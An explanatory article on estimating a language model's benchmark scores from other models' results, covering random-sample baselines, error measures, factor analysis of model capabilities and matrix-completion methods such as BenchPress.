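# Predicting an LLM's Benchmark Scores from Other Models' Results, and What the Data Cost

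## What is predicted, and from which records?

Benchmark score prediction means using existing results to estimate how well a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would do on a test without running the whole test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 school and university subjects, while SWE-bench Verified requires a model to fix real bugs in software projects. Developers use benchmarks to decide which version of a model to release, and customers use them to choose between models.

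A developer who has a new model's scores on five benchmarks and wants its scores on forty more can either run the forty or estimate the scores from the five she has and earlier models' results on all forty-five. If she estimates them, the new model is the *target model* and the earlier ones are the *source models* (some papers write "anchor models"). The benchmarks or questions she runs on the target to predict the others are *probes*.

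Forty benchmarks is a realistic number. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares Kimi with five rival models in a table of 51 rows, a few of which are the same benchmark under different conditions. Where rivals had no public score, Moonshot ran some of the benchmarks itself and marked these roughly eighty scores with asterisks. About a quarter of the cells still have a dash instead of a score.

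Release tables also account for only a small part of the cost of testing. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) count 40 rows of language benchmarks for another 2026 release, Qwen3.5, and note that researchers run the same tests many more times during development to compare saved versions of a model and different training choices. Research on cheaper testing has grown quickly since 2024, and Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 119 papers on it in their survey, *Are We Testing Too Much?*

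### Items, scores and the score matrix

An *item* is one question or task within a benchmark. An *aggregate score* is a model's overall result, such as 71% correct. An *item-level record* lists the model's result on each item, so it shows which 29% the model got wrong. The item-level record determines the aggregate score, but not the reverse. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects evaluation results from many sources into one public database. Each run has a summary file for aggregate scores and an optional companion file with the prompts, answers and item scores.

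A *score matrix* is a table of aggregate scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Moonshot's table is a small score matrix with the rows and columns swapped. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a larger one from public sources, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and found scores for 2,604 of its 11,172 cells. The database that Batzner and colleagues describe is larger and emptier. It covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which would make about 50 million cells, and it held a little over 200,000 aggregate results in May 2026.

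The columns can also be items. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. The source models' rows are mostly full, while the target's row has only a few entries.

The score in each cell depends on the test set-up as well as the model. LLaMA 65B, for example, has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the tests were run with different software. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore claim only that their method estimates the score suggested by the public record, which could differ from the result of a carefully controlled run.

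### Two prediction tasks

The literature uses the same words ("efficient evaluation", "matrix completion") for two quite different jobs.

*Cross-benchmark prediction* uses the target's scores on some benchmarks to estimate its score on a benchmark that nobody has run on it. This is what the developer with five scores needs to do. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) splits the models on record into a training group and a held-out group, and estimates from the training group how strongly each pair of benchmarks is correlated. He then uses a few of each held-out model's scores to predict the rest. The method needs only aggregate scores, which companies and leaderboards publish for free. One of his matrices pools nine leaderboards and covers 118 models on 114 benchmarks, with 31% of the cells filled.

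*Within-benchmark prediction* estimates the target model's full score on a benchmark from its results on a few of that benchmark's items. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods for doing this on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. Each method uses the source models' results on every item, chooses at most 50 items to run on the target, and estimates the target's full score from its results on those items.

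Within-benchmark prediction takes far more data than cross-benchmark prediction. It uses one number per item from each source model instead of one per benchmark, and MMLU alone has about 14,000 items. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) introduces WILD, a collection that covers 65 models and 109,564 items. If every model answered every item, WILD would contain about 7 million results, for fewer models than the 84 in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix.

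(There are methods on the border. Some choose a small set of items from several benchmarks at once and estimate all the scores together, and Ling and colleagues file these with the cross-benchmark methods. Others choose items by their text alone and need no source models.)

The two jobs also give the developer different kinds of evidence. Cross-benchmark prediction needs only the five scores she already has, but she has no results from her model on the other forty tests. If the model has an odd weakness, say with very long documents, that none of the five benchmarks tests, the estimate will miss it. Within-benchmark prediction at 50 items each means running 2,000 items, and every estimate then rests partly on the model's own answers to that benchmark. It saves much work only on long benchmarks. AIME 2025, a mathematics contest that appears in most release tables, has 30 problems, so there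 is hardly anything to skip.

### Closed and open-weight models

How a researcher gets these records depends on the kind of model. A *closed model* is one that outsiders can use only by sending text to its owner's service and getting text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, a 2026 paper, notes that the service may use several models and extra processing steps that outsiders can't see. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. An *API* (application programming interface) lets a program send prompts to a model on someone else's servers and receive the answers. API providers usually charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word.

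A researcher who lacks the item-level record for an open-weight model can produce it at any time by paying for the compute. For a closed model, somebody has to buy the answers through the API, and nobody can do that once the owner withdraws the model. The very large item-level collections therefore tend to consist of open-weight models. *SparseEval* (2026), which presents a within-benchmark method, uses about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Aggregate scores exist for both kinds of model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix includes 47 closed and 35 open-weight models among those whose status they record. For the strongest closed models, cross-benchmark prediction may be the only option that does not start with a large API bill.

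### The random-sample baseline

One method needs no source models at all. Pick items at random, run the target on them and report the average. Its error is easy to work out. If the model would get a share *p* of the whole benchmark right, and the sample has *n* items, the standard error (roughly, the typical miss that comes from the luck of the draw) is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a model that is right 60% of the time, the standard error is √(0.24/50), or about 6.9 points, with 50 items and about 3.5 points with 200. About 95% of samples land within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so this model could easily score anywhere from 46% to 74% on a 50-item sample. The table gives the same model's error at several sample sizes, using the normal approximation. The next part defines the measures used in the last two columns.

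| Random items run | Standard error (points) | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The formula does not include the benchmark's length. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 50 random items are as informative about a benchmark of 14,000 questions as about one of 2,000. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many items. This leaves room for cleverer methods, because the baseline at 50 items is too imprecise to separate most competing models, and adding items quickly gets expensive.

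But the baseline is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over many draws. The developer can also calculate how large the error is likely to be without assuming anything about other models. An estimate that borrows from source models can be wrong in the same direction every time, with no warning. A within-benchmark method is therefore worth using only if it has a smaller error than the plain average at the same number of items. Zhang and colleagues found that this is fairly easy to achieve when the target resembles the source models and hard when it is stronger than all of them.

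Cross-benchmark prediction needs a slightly more careful comparison because nobody runs any items from the missing benchmarks. At minimum, the prediction should beat guessing the average score of past models. If the developer runs the probes only to make the prediction, I think it is more relevant to ask whether the prediction also beats the harder baseline of estimating each score from a small random sample of every benchmark she cares about, for the same total cost.

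### Measuring the error

Suppose a method predicts ten scores and misses by 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 12 and 30 points. The *mean absolute error* is the average miss, 7 points. The *median absolute error* is 4.5 points, halfway between the two middle misses, so half the predictions miss by less and half by more. If the worst miss were 60 points instead of 30, the mean would rise to 10 and the median would stay at 4.5.

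Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors for BenchPress, their cross-benchmark method, because a few very large misses would dominate the mean. The median describes the typical error, but someone about to publish forty predicted scores would also want to know whether one could be off by 30 points. Zhang and colleagues report the mean error over all target models. *SparseEval* also uses the mean, along with Kendall's τ, which measures how well the predicted scores preserve the ranking of the models.

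So a median error of 4.8 points in one paper and a mean error of 5.5 in another do not show which method is better. In the table above, random sampling of 50 items has both a mean error of 5.5 points and a median error of 4.7. The gap between mean and median is wider when the errors are lopsided, as in the ten-score example.

Papers also differ in which predictions they count. Zeng and Papailiopoulos reveal five scores of a newly released model and predict the others. Their median error is 4.83 points, but they count the five revealed scores as errors of zero, which lowers the median.

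Smola uses a third kind of measure, *R²*, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than guessing the average of past models. Unlike an error in points, R² takes into account how much scores vary. A 3-point error is very good on a benchmark where scores run from 10% to 80%, but useless on one where every recent model scores between 88% and 93%, since guessing 90% each time would do as well. But an R² of 0.9 does not by itself give the developer a margin of error in points, which is probably what she wants to know.

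### Prediction from training compute

Other work predicts a model's benchmark results from the amount of computation used to train it, without testing the model or using its other scores. Researchers count this computation in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from this amount. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the accuracy attainable with a given amount of training computation. At 10²⁴ operations, they estimate 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

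Those figures are close to a ceiling, since by design about 98% of models with that budget should score at or below them. Models with similar budgets vary widely below it because their developers chose different training data and fine-tuning methods. A ceiling helps somebody planning a training run, but the developer with five scores has already trained her model, and its results on other tests reflect the data and fine-tuning choices that a compute figure leaves out.

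## Why do a few scores reveal the others?

The developer can learn something about the other forty scores from her five only because benchmarks overlap a great deal. Models that do well on graduate science questions usually also do well at programming and competition mathematics, even though the tests share no questions. Researchers measure the overlap by finding the fewest hidden numbers per model that would reproduce the whole score matrix.

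### Rank and hidden factors

In a simple example with three models and three benchmarks, each model has one hidden number, its general ability. Each benchmark also has a hidden number, the points a model scores on it per unit of ability. A model's score on a benchmark is the product of these two numbers.

| Model | Ability | Maths (10 per unit) | Knowledge (20 per unit) | Coding (30 per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
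| A | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

This table has a *rank* of 1, because one hidden factor reproduces all of it. If a fourth model scores 50 on Knowledge, its ability must be 50/20 = 2.5, so it will score 25 on Maths and 75 on Coding.

Next, we can give each model a second hidden number that measures how much it leans towards maths and away from coding. Each unit of lean adds 5 points to Maths, subtracts 5 from Coding and doesn't change Knowledge.

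| Model | Ability | Lean | Maths | Knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 25 | 60 | 95 |

The rank is now 2, so one probe is no longer enough. The fourth model still has an ability of 2.5, but its Maths score could be 20 or 30, depending on its lean. If the developer also runs Maths and the model scores 30, she can work out that its lean is +1 and that it will score 70 on Coding. A second knowledge benchmark would not help, because it would only measure ability again. She needs at least as many probes as there are factors, and the probes have to measure different things.

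Real tables are never this tidy, so researchers ask how much of the *variance* a few factors explain. Variance is the average squared distance between a score and its benchmark's average. If two factors explain 90% of it, the remaining squared errors total a tenth of those from guessing each benchmark's average. This resembles an R² of 0.9, but researchers usually fit the factors to the same scores they then explain.

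One common tool, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Another, *factor analysis*, treats each score as a mix of hidden factors plus an error specific to that benchmark. A benchmark's *loading* on a factor is the weight of that factor in the mix.

### From intelligence tests to language models

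Psychologists developed factor analysis to study people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor behind all of them. In human data the largest factor accounts for roughly 40 to 50% of the variance.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied the method to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, core language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with higher reasoning scores and lower language-modelling scores, so a change that helps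 on one factor may hurt on another.

The sample was small, though, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The factor model also fitted poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. Its comparative fit index, a standard measure of how well such a model matches the data, was 0.70, below the usual minimum of 0.90 given in Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

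Ilić and Gignac (2023) used far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies to leave 591, and analysed 12 tests. Two larger samples with looser pruning gave very similar results. They expected the tests to form four groups, modelled on human abilities such as fluid reasoning and reading. Kearns reports that the four-group version did not fit. The version that fit has one general factor behind every test and a smaller factor that combines knowledge and reading. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite the same study as finding 85%, but Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also gives 66%.

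Other researchers have used the factors to make predictions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and two co-authors (2024) reduced 77 models' scores on seven standard benchmarks to three components. According to Kearns, the three explain 96.7% of the variance, and the first alone explains about 80%. Ruan then used a model's position on the components to predict its results on other tasks. Simple benchmarks without tools or long sequences of steps could predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, and these predictions were more accurate than ones based on training compute. Ruan's explanation is that families of models differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and benchmark scores already reflect that difference.

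In 2025 Greg Burnham examined a broader set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. He started with the data behind Epoch AI's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with values from nearest neighbours. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight but captured only about half the variance. The second was barely larger than one would expect from random numbers. A colleague recognised it as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models, and the five models that score highest on it all belong to that family. It gives high weight to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

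### The rank of the 2026 score matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the rank of their 84-by-133 matrix in two ways. First, they hid some of the known scores, predicted them with one factor, two factors, three and so on, and measured the error. (The next part explains how the predictions are made.) The error was lowest with two factors and rose with more. This test is better evidence of the rank than variance explained, because an unnecessary factor always improves the fit to known scores but tends to worsen predictions of hidden ones.

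Their second test works without filling in missing scores. They searched the matrix for sub-tables in which every model has a score on every benchmark, subtracted each benchmark's average, and measured how much of the remaining variance the leading factors explain. The last column below adds the smallest share of variance that the top two factors could explain in a table of that shape.

| Benchmarks | Models | First factor | First two factors | Lowest possible for two |
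|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

The size of a table sets a minimum for the share of variance that the two largest components explain. After the averages are subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so the two largest of the five components must cover at least 40% of the variance even if the scores are pure noise. The actual figures are far above these minimums, so the finding is hard to dismiss as an artefact of small tables. But six or seven models are very few, and the only sub-table with a decent number of models has just four benchmarks, which two factors will almost always fit well.

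### How far the inference goes

Language models may have more than two abilities. A third or fourth could exist and still make predictions worse, because there are too few scores to estimate it. Each factor needs one number for every model and one for every benchmark, or 217 numbers for this matrix. Two factors take 434, which the 2,604 known scores can support. Five would take 1,085, leaving fewer than three scores per number.

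Even the evidence for a second factor depends on how the test is set up. Zeng and Papailiopoulos worried that their method might copy from a near-identical sibling of the target model, so they repeated the rank test with the newest 17 models removed together, predicting each one from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two factors still did best when they rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near 0 and 100. On raw scores, one, two and three factors performed about equally well.

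The range of release dates is a bigger problem. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated. An old generation of models averages 40 on both, a new generation averages 80 on both, and within each generation the scores scatter at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. With equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation between the benchmarks is 400/425, or 0.94, yet within either generation it is zero. A method that predicted scores from a model's generation alone would have a median error of about 3.4 points. So a small error across a matrix that spans several years does not show that a method can tell contemporary models apart, which is usually what a buyer or developer cares about. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about its own correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

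Krakauer found that the first component explains 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models, released over several years, on five benchmarks. To see whether the pattern held within shorter periods, he split the models by release date and used four benchmarks: MMLU, two mathematics tests and a programming test. The first component explains 92% of the variance for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven from the next six months, and 64% for four released after that. By the last period, developers had begun to release *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second factor, depth of search as opposed to breadth of recall, appeared with these models.

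He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. Another explanation is that once the best models all score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and partly due to luck, so the benchmark's correlation with others falls regardless of the models' abilities. Either way, the general factor looks weaker among recent models than across all models.

Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between scores. Kearns analysed open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between two subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that the model's number of parameters predicts. He concludes that the general factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. The drop suggests a more modest conclusion to me, since most of the correlation remains.

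Any exact count of factors is doubtful, because the same thesis found that the number of large factors can depend on how the scores are scaled. A standard test suggested five factors, and in an ordinary factor analysis one of them accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. When Kearns rescaled the scores with an S-shaped curve and added parameter count to the model, two factors of similar size (41% and 36%) replaced it. Rescaling without parameter count gave 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have split the dominant factor.

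Finally, benchmarks are not a random sample of everything a model might do. Of the 133 benchmarks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, 70 test mathematics, coding or agent tasks, which are areas where developers compete, and none test speech or robotics. The matrix's low rank therefore describes the tests that developers like to publish.

### What do the factors mean?

The first factor in the 2026 matrix ranks models almost as their average scores do, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top and small or old models at the bottom. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction and with broadly similar strength. The reason such a factor exists is disputed.

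Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but every lab improves all of them at once because customers want them all. The Claude factor is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

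Krakauer adds two mechanisms that could make scores correlate without a single underlying ability. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so the models may share strengths. Developers also optimise for benchmarks they know about, which has no close parallel in human testing. Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument about people in 1916, proposing that mental tests correlate because each one draws on an overlapping sample of many small processes. On that view, the general factor is a useful summary of a person's scores but does not cause them.

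The second factor has two competing interpretations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mainly read it as a lean towards certain domains, with long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and web-search agents and competition mathematics at the other. It does not rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes out above the much stronger GPT-5.5. The other interpretation, which they credit to *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), is that the factor reflects *task preparation*, meaning how much a model has trained on the kind of task a benchmark contains.

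The results partly match Epoch AI's. Four of the five models at the coding end are Claude models, and mathematics is again at the opposite end. But the two analyses differ on agent tasks. Computer-use tasks are at the same end as Claude in one, while web-search tasks are at the opposite end from Claude in the other. Dates may also have an effect that neither interpretation mentions. Two of the five benchmarks at the mathematics end are contests from 2026, and few older models have been tested on them, so their loadings depend heavily on recent models.

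The two readings could both be right, because a lab that cares about coding will also train more on coding tasks. If the second factor is a stable lean, a couple of well-chosen probes will reveal it. But if it is preparation, the developer can change it in the last weeks of training, for example by adding thousands of competition problems. Her model's mathematics scores would then rise, and probes in other subjects would not detect the increase.

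Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on 43 benchmarks without using any other benchmark from the same category, and found no detectable change in the error. So a mathematics score is about as predictable without other mathematics scores. This doesn't settle the deep-versus-contingent question, because the same result would appear in the deep world and in one where labs push every category at once. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. But as Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also get more attention, which would bias the sample.

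The dispute hardly matters for predicting the forty benchmarks in a release table, since the labs' scores rise together in either world. It matters for a customer with a private test, such as a hospital that wants to know how well a model summarises patient notes. Public scores would be a fair guide for the hospital in the deep world, but might be of very little use in the contingent one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, describes what capability indices measure as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which is related to capability but clearly not the same thing. Measuring that propensity is enough for predicting benchmark scores, but the hospital needs to know about the capability itself.

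### Does the pattern hold for single items?

Other models' results also help predict how a model does on individual items, but much less than they help predict its scores on whole benchmarks. Fisch and colleagues used other models' item-level records to sharpen estimates of a target's score on five text-generation benchmarks, and their confidence intervals were at most 30% narrower than those from the target's own answers alone. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance, so an interval 0.7 times as wide leaves 0.7², or 49%, of the variance unexplained. At best, then, the other models' records explained about half of the variation between items, which narrows the interval about as much as running twice as many items. Across whole benchmarks, two factors explained over 90% of the variation in the complete sub-tables.

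The hidden structure of items may be just as simple. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical model from educational testing, gives each model an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *β* and a sensitivity *α*. In its basic form, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is

*α*(*θ* − *β*)

Apart from a constant for each item (−*αβ*), this is the ability-times-points rule of the first worked table, so a table of these values has one hidden factor. Fisch and colleagues note that a table with a few hidden factors need not follow this rule. Such a table can also describe a model that is strong on mathematics items and weak on writing items, which a single ability cannot.

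But researchers see only right or wrong answers, never the odds. If a model has a 60% chance on each of 1,000 independent items, even someone who knew that figure exactly could not predict which 400 or so it will miss. Its overall score would still be close to 60%, because luck on individual items mostly cancels out.

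## How does matrix completion fill in a missing benchmark score?

The developer can treat her new model as one more row of the score matrix, with five cells filled and forty empty. *Matrix completion* fills the empty cells by assuming that a few hidden factors explain most of the variation in the scores. The methods come largely from recommender systems, where they are used to predict how viewers would rate films they haven't rated.

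### From film ratings to model scores

A film site's table of ratings has a row for each viewer and a column for each film, and nearly all of it is empty. *Collaborative filtering* predicts a viewer's missing rating from the ratings of people who agree with that viewer about other films. For benchmarks, the simplest version finds the source models whose scores are closest to the target's on the benchmarks they share, and averages those models' scores on the missing one.

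*Matrix factorisation* goes further and gives every row and column a short list of hidden numbers. To predict a cell, it multiplies each of the row's numbers by the column's matching number and adds the products. In the ability-and-lean table above, for example, model A's Coding score is 1 × 30 + 1 × (−5) = 25. With real data the hidden numbers are unknown, so a program starts with random ones and adjusts them to minimise the sum of squared differences between the predicted and known scores.

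In *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this to published scores for 72 models on 29 tasks, with 56% of the cells filled. They also tried *neural collaborative filtering*, which feeds the two lists of hidden numbers into a small neural network instead of multiplying them. A third version also gives the network facts about the model and the task, such as the model's size and family and the ability the task tests, and a fourth uses only those facts.

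| Method | Average miss (points) | Exact rank on the task | Within two ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 9.5 | 44% | 83% |
| Neural version | 8.9 | 42% | 85% |
| Neural version with facts | 7.9 | 45% | 85% |
| Facts only | 8.6 | 33% | 84% |

These errors are large, but they could only get so small because published scores for the same model on the same task often differed between sources, typically by up to 10 points. The ranking figures are also fragile, since each test hid only 5% of about 1,170 known scores, or just under 60. A harder test used a HELM leaderboard of 68 models and 16 tasks, with half of the scores hidden. Matrix factorisation gave the exact rank in 10% of cases and came within two places in 39%.

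The number of factors may be part of the problem. With ten factors, the program had to learn ten hidden numbers for each of 72 models and 29 tasks, or 1,010 in total, from about 1,110 scores. That is barely one score per number, compared with more than five if it had used two factors.

They also predicted twelve models, mostly the largest in their families, once with no scores from the target and once with two scores picked at random. The two scores reduced the squared error for eight of the models and increased it for four, doubling it for Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. So two scores can make a prediction worse, and it matters which ones the developer picks.

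Some matrix completion methods also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies *probabilistic matrix factorisation* to a matrix of scores for models that handle both images and text. This method treats each score as a product of hidden numbers plus random noise. The paper uses a sampling technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw many plausible sets of hidden numbers, rather than finding a single best set. Each set gives its own prediction for an empty cell. If the predictions are 60, 61 and 63, the known scores constrain the missing one well, but if they are 35, 60 and 80, the prediction is little better than a guess.

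Zhao and colleagues recommend first running the tasks whose predicted scores are most uncertain, and found that this quickly reduces the error on the rest. Because the choice of tasks depends on the model being tested, this method should suit an unusual model better than a fixed list would.

### BenchPress step by step

Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed BenchPress at Microsoft Research. It uses matrix factorisation with two factors, the number that worked best in their rank tests. They compared twelve prediction methods on seven score scales and chose a combination of method and scale that was close to the most accurate and could fill every cell. BenchPress has four steps.

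**Changing the scale.** Percentages are squeezed together near 0 and 100. A model that goes from 50% to 55% has eliminated a tenth of its mistakes, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has eliminated half of them. BenchPress therefore replaces each percentage *s* with its *logit*:

ln( *s* / (100 − *s*) )

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% becomes 0, 55% becomes 0.20, 90% becomes 2.20 and 95% becomes 2.94, so an improvement from 90% to 95% now counts almost four times as much as one from 50% to 55%. A few columns, such as ratings from the programming site Codeforces, are not percentages and are left unchanged.

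BenchPress standardises each value by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by the benchmark's standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average of the models with a score on that benchmark. Without this step, benchmarks with widely spread scores would dominate the fit.

**Fitting.** BenchPress predicts the standardised score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

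*g* + (*r*(*m*) − *g*) + (*c*(*b*) − *g*) + *u*₁(*m*)·*v*₁(*b*) + *u*₂(*m*)·*v*₂(*b*)

- *g* is the average of all known standardised scores.
- *r*(*m*) is the average of model *m*'s known standardised scores, so *r*(*m*) − *g* is the *model offset*, or how strong the model is overall.
- *c*(*b*) is the average of benchmark *b*'s known standardised scores, so *c*(*b*) − *g* is the *benchmark offset*, or how easy the benchmark is.
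- *u*₁(*m*) and *u*₂(*m*) are the model's two hidden numbers, and *v*₁(*b*) and *v*₂(*b*) are the benchmark's. Their products make up the *residual*, which corrects for whatever the offsets miss, such as a lean towards coding.

Standardising makes every column average zero, so *g* and the benchmark offsets are also zero, and the prediction is the model offset plus the residual. The last step brings the benchmark's difficulty back into the prediction.

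The offsets are plain averages, so the program only has to find the *u*s and *v*s. Write *x*(*m*, *b*) for a known standardised score and *x̂*(*m*, *b*) for the prediction above. The program looks for the hidden numbers that minimise

Σ [ *x*(*m*, *b*) − *x̂*(*m*, *b*) ]² + *λ* · (sum of the squares of all the *u*s and *v*s)

where Σ adds up the known cells only. The second term is a penalty on large hidden numbers, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos set its strength, *λ*, to 0.1.

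Finding the *u*s and *v*s together is awkward because they multiply each other. But if the program holds the *v*s fixed, finding each model's *u*s is an ordinary regression with an exact solution, and the same is true of the *v*s when the *u*s are fixed. *Alternating least squares* starts with random *v*s, solves for the *u*s, uses those to solve for new *v*s, and repeats. The result can depend on the starting numbers, so BenchPress does this from ten random starts and averages the ten completed tables.

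The penalty matters most for models with few scores. With only one factor, the solution for a model would be

*u* = Σ *v*·*e* / (Σ *v*² + *λ*)

where *e* is the part of each known score that the offsets leave unexplained. Suppose a model has a single known score, with *e* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.3. Without the penalty, *u* would be 1.67, enough to reproduce that one score exactly. With the penalty it is 0.15/0.19, or 0.79, so the program believes only about half of the deviation. If the model had ten such scores, *u* would be 1.5, because ten results in the same direction are much harder to put down to chance.

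**Inverting.** BenchPress multiplies the prediction by the benchmark's standard deviation, adds back the benchmark's average, and turns the logit into a percentage again.

### One cell by hand

Suppose the developer's model has standardised scores of 1.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 on her five probes. Their average, 0.8, is the model offset. She wants to predict the model's score on a coding benchmark with a mean of 0.4 on the logit scale (about 60%) and a standard deviation of 1. The fit assigns the hidden numbers 0.5 and −0.2 to the model and 0.4 and 0.5 to the benchmark, so the residual is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 0.1.

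The standardised prediction is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Multiplying by 1 and adding 0.4 gives a logit of 1.3. She converts a logit *z* back into a percentage with 100 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which here gives about 79%.

Most of this prediction comes from the offset. Without the residual, the prediction would have been 77%, a difference of less than two points. On a nearly solved benchmark, where the average logit is 3 (about 95%), the same residual would move the prediction only from 97.8% to 98.0%.

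The example also shows a weakness of the offset. A standardised score compares a model only with the other models on record for that benchmark. An old benchmark's average includes GPT-3.5, while the average for AIME 2026 comes mostly from recent models. A strong new model might be one standard deviation above average on the old benchmark but average on AIME 2026. Its offset then depends on the mix of old and new benchmarks among its probes, and the residual has to correct for that. The hidden numbers may therefore partly reflect which models were tested on which benchmarks.

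### How accurate is it?

In their main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining scores. They repeated this with different random splits, for about 20,000 predictions per method. The median error was 4.63 points. The table compares several methods on the same logit scale. Some methods make no prediction when too few models or benchmarks overlap, so the last column gives the share of hidden scores each could predict.

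| Method | Median error (points) | Cells predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's average | 10.0 | 100% |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation, single best fit | 8.2 | 100% |
| Two factors, no offsets (Soft-Impute) | 5.1 | 100% |
| Regression on the most similar models | 4.7 | 72% |
| Regression on the most similar benchmarks | 4.7 | 79% |
| BenchPress | 4.6 | 100% |

BenchPress more than halves the error of guessing the average, but it barely beats simple regression where regression works. Its main advantage is that it always gives an answer. (The second row uses the same family of model as Zhao and colleagues but without their sampling or their changes for sparse data, so it is not a test of their method.)

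In a sparse table, regression on similar benchmarks can rely on correlations that arose by chance. Of the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check, 127 have a neighbour with a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative. But pairs of benchmarks often share only five to twelve models. Two unrelated benchmarks with five models in common have about a 7% chance of a correlation that strong, so a benchmark with a hundred such candidates would almost certainly have at least one close neighbour by luck. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web-search agents, based on five shared models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against reading any real similarity into that figure.

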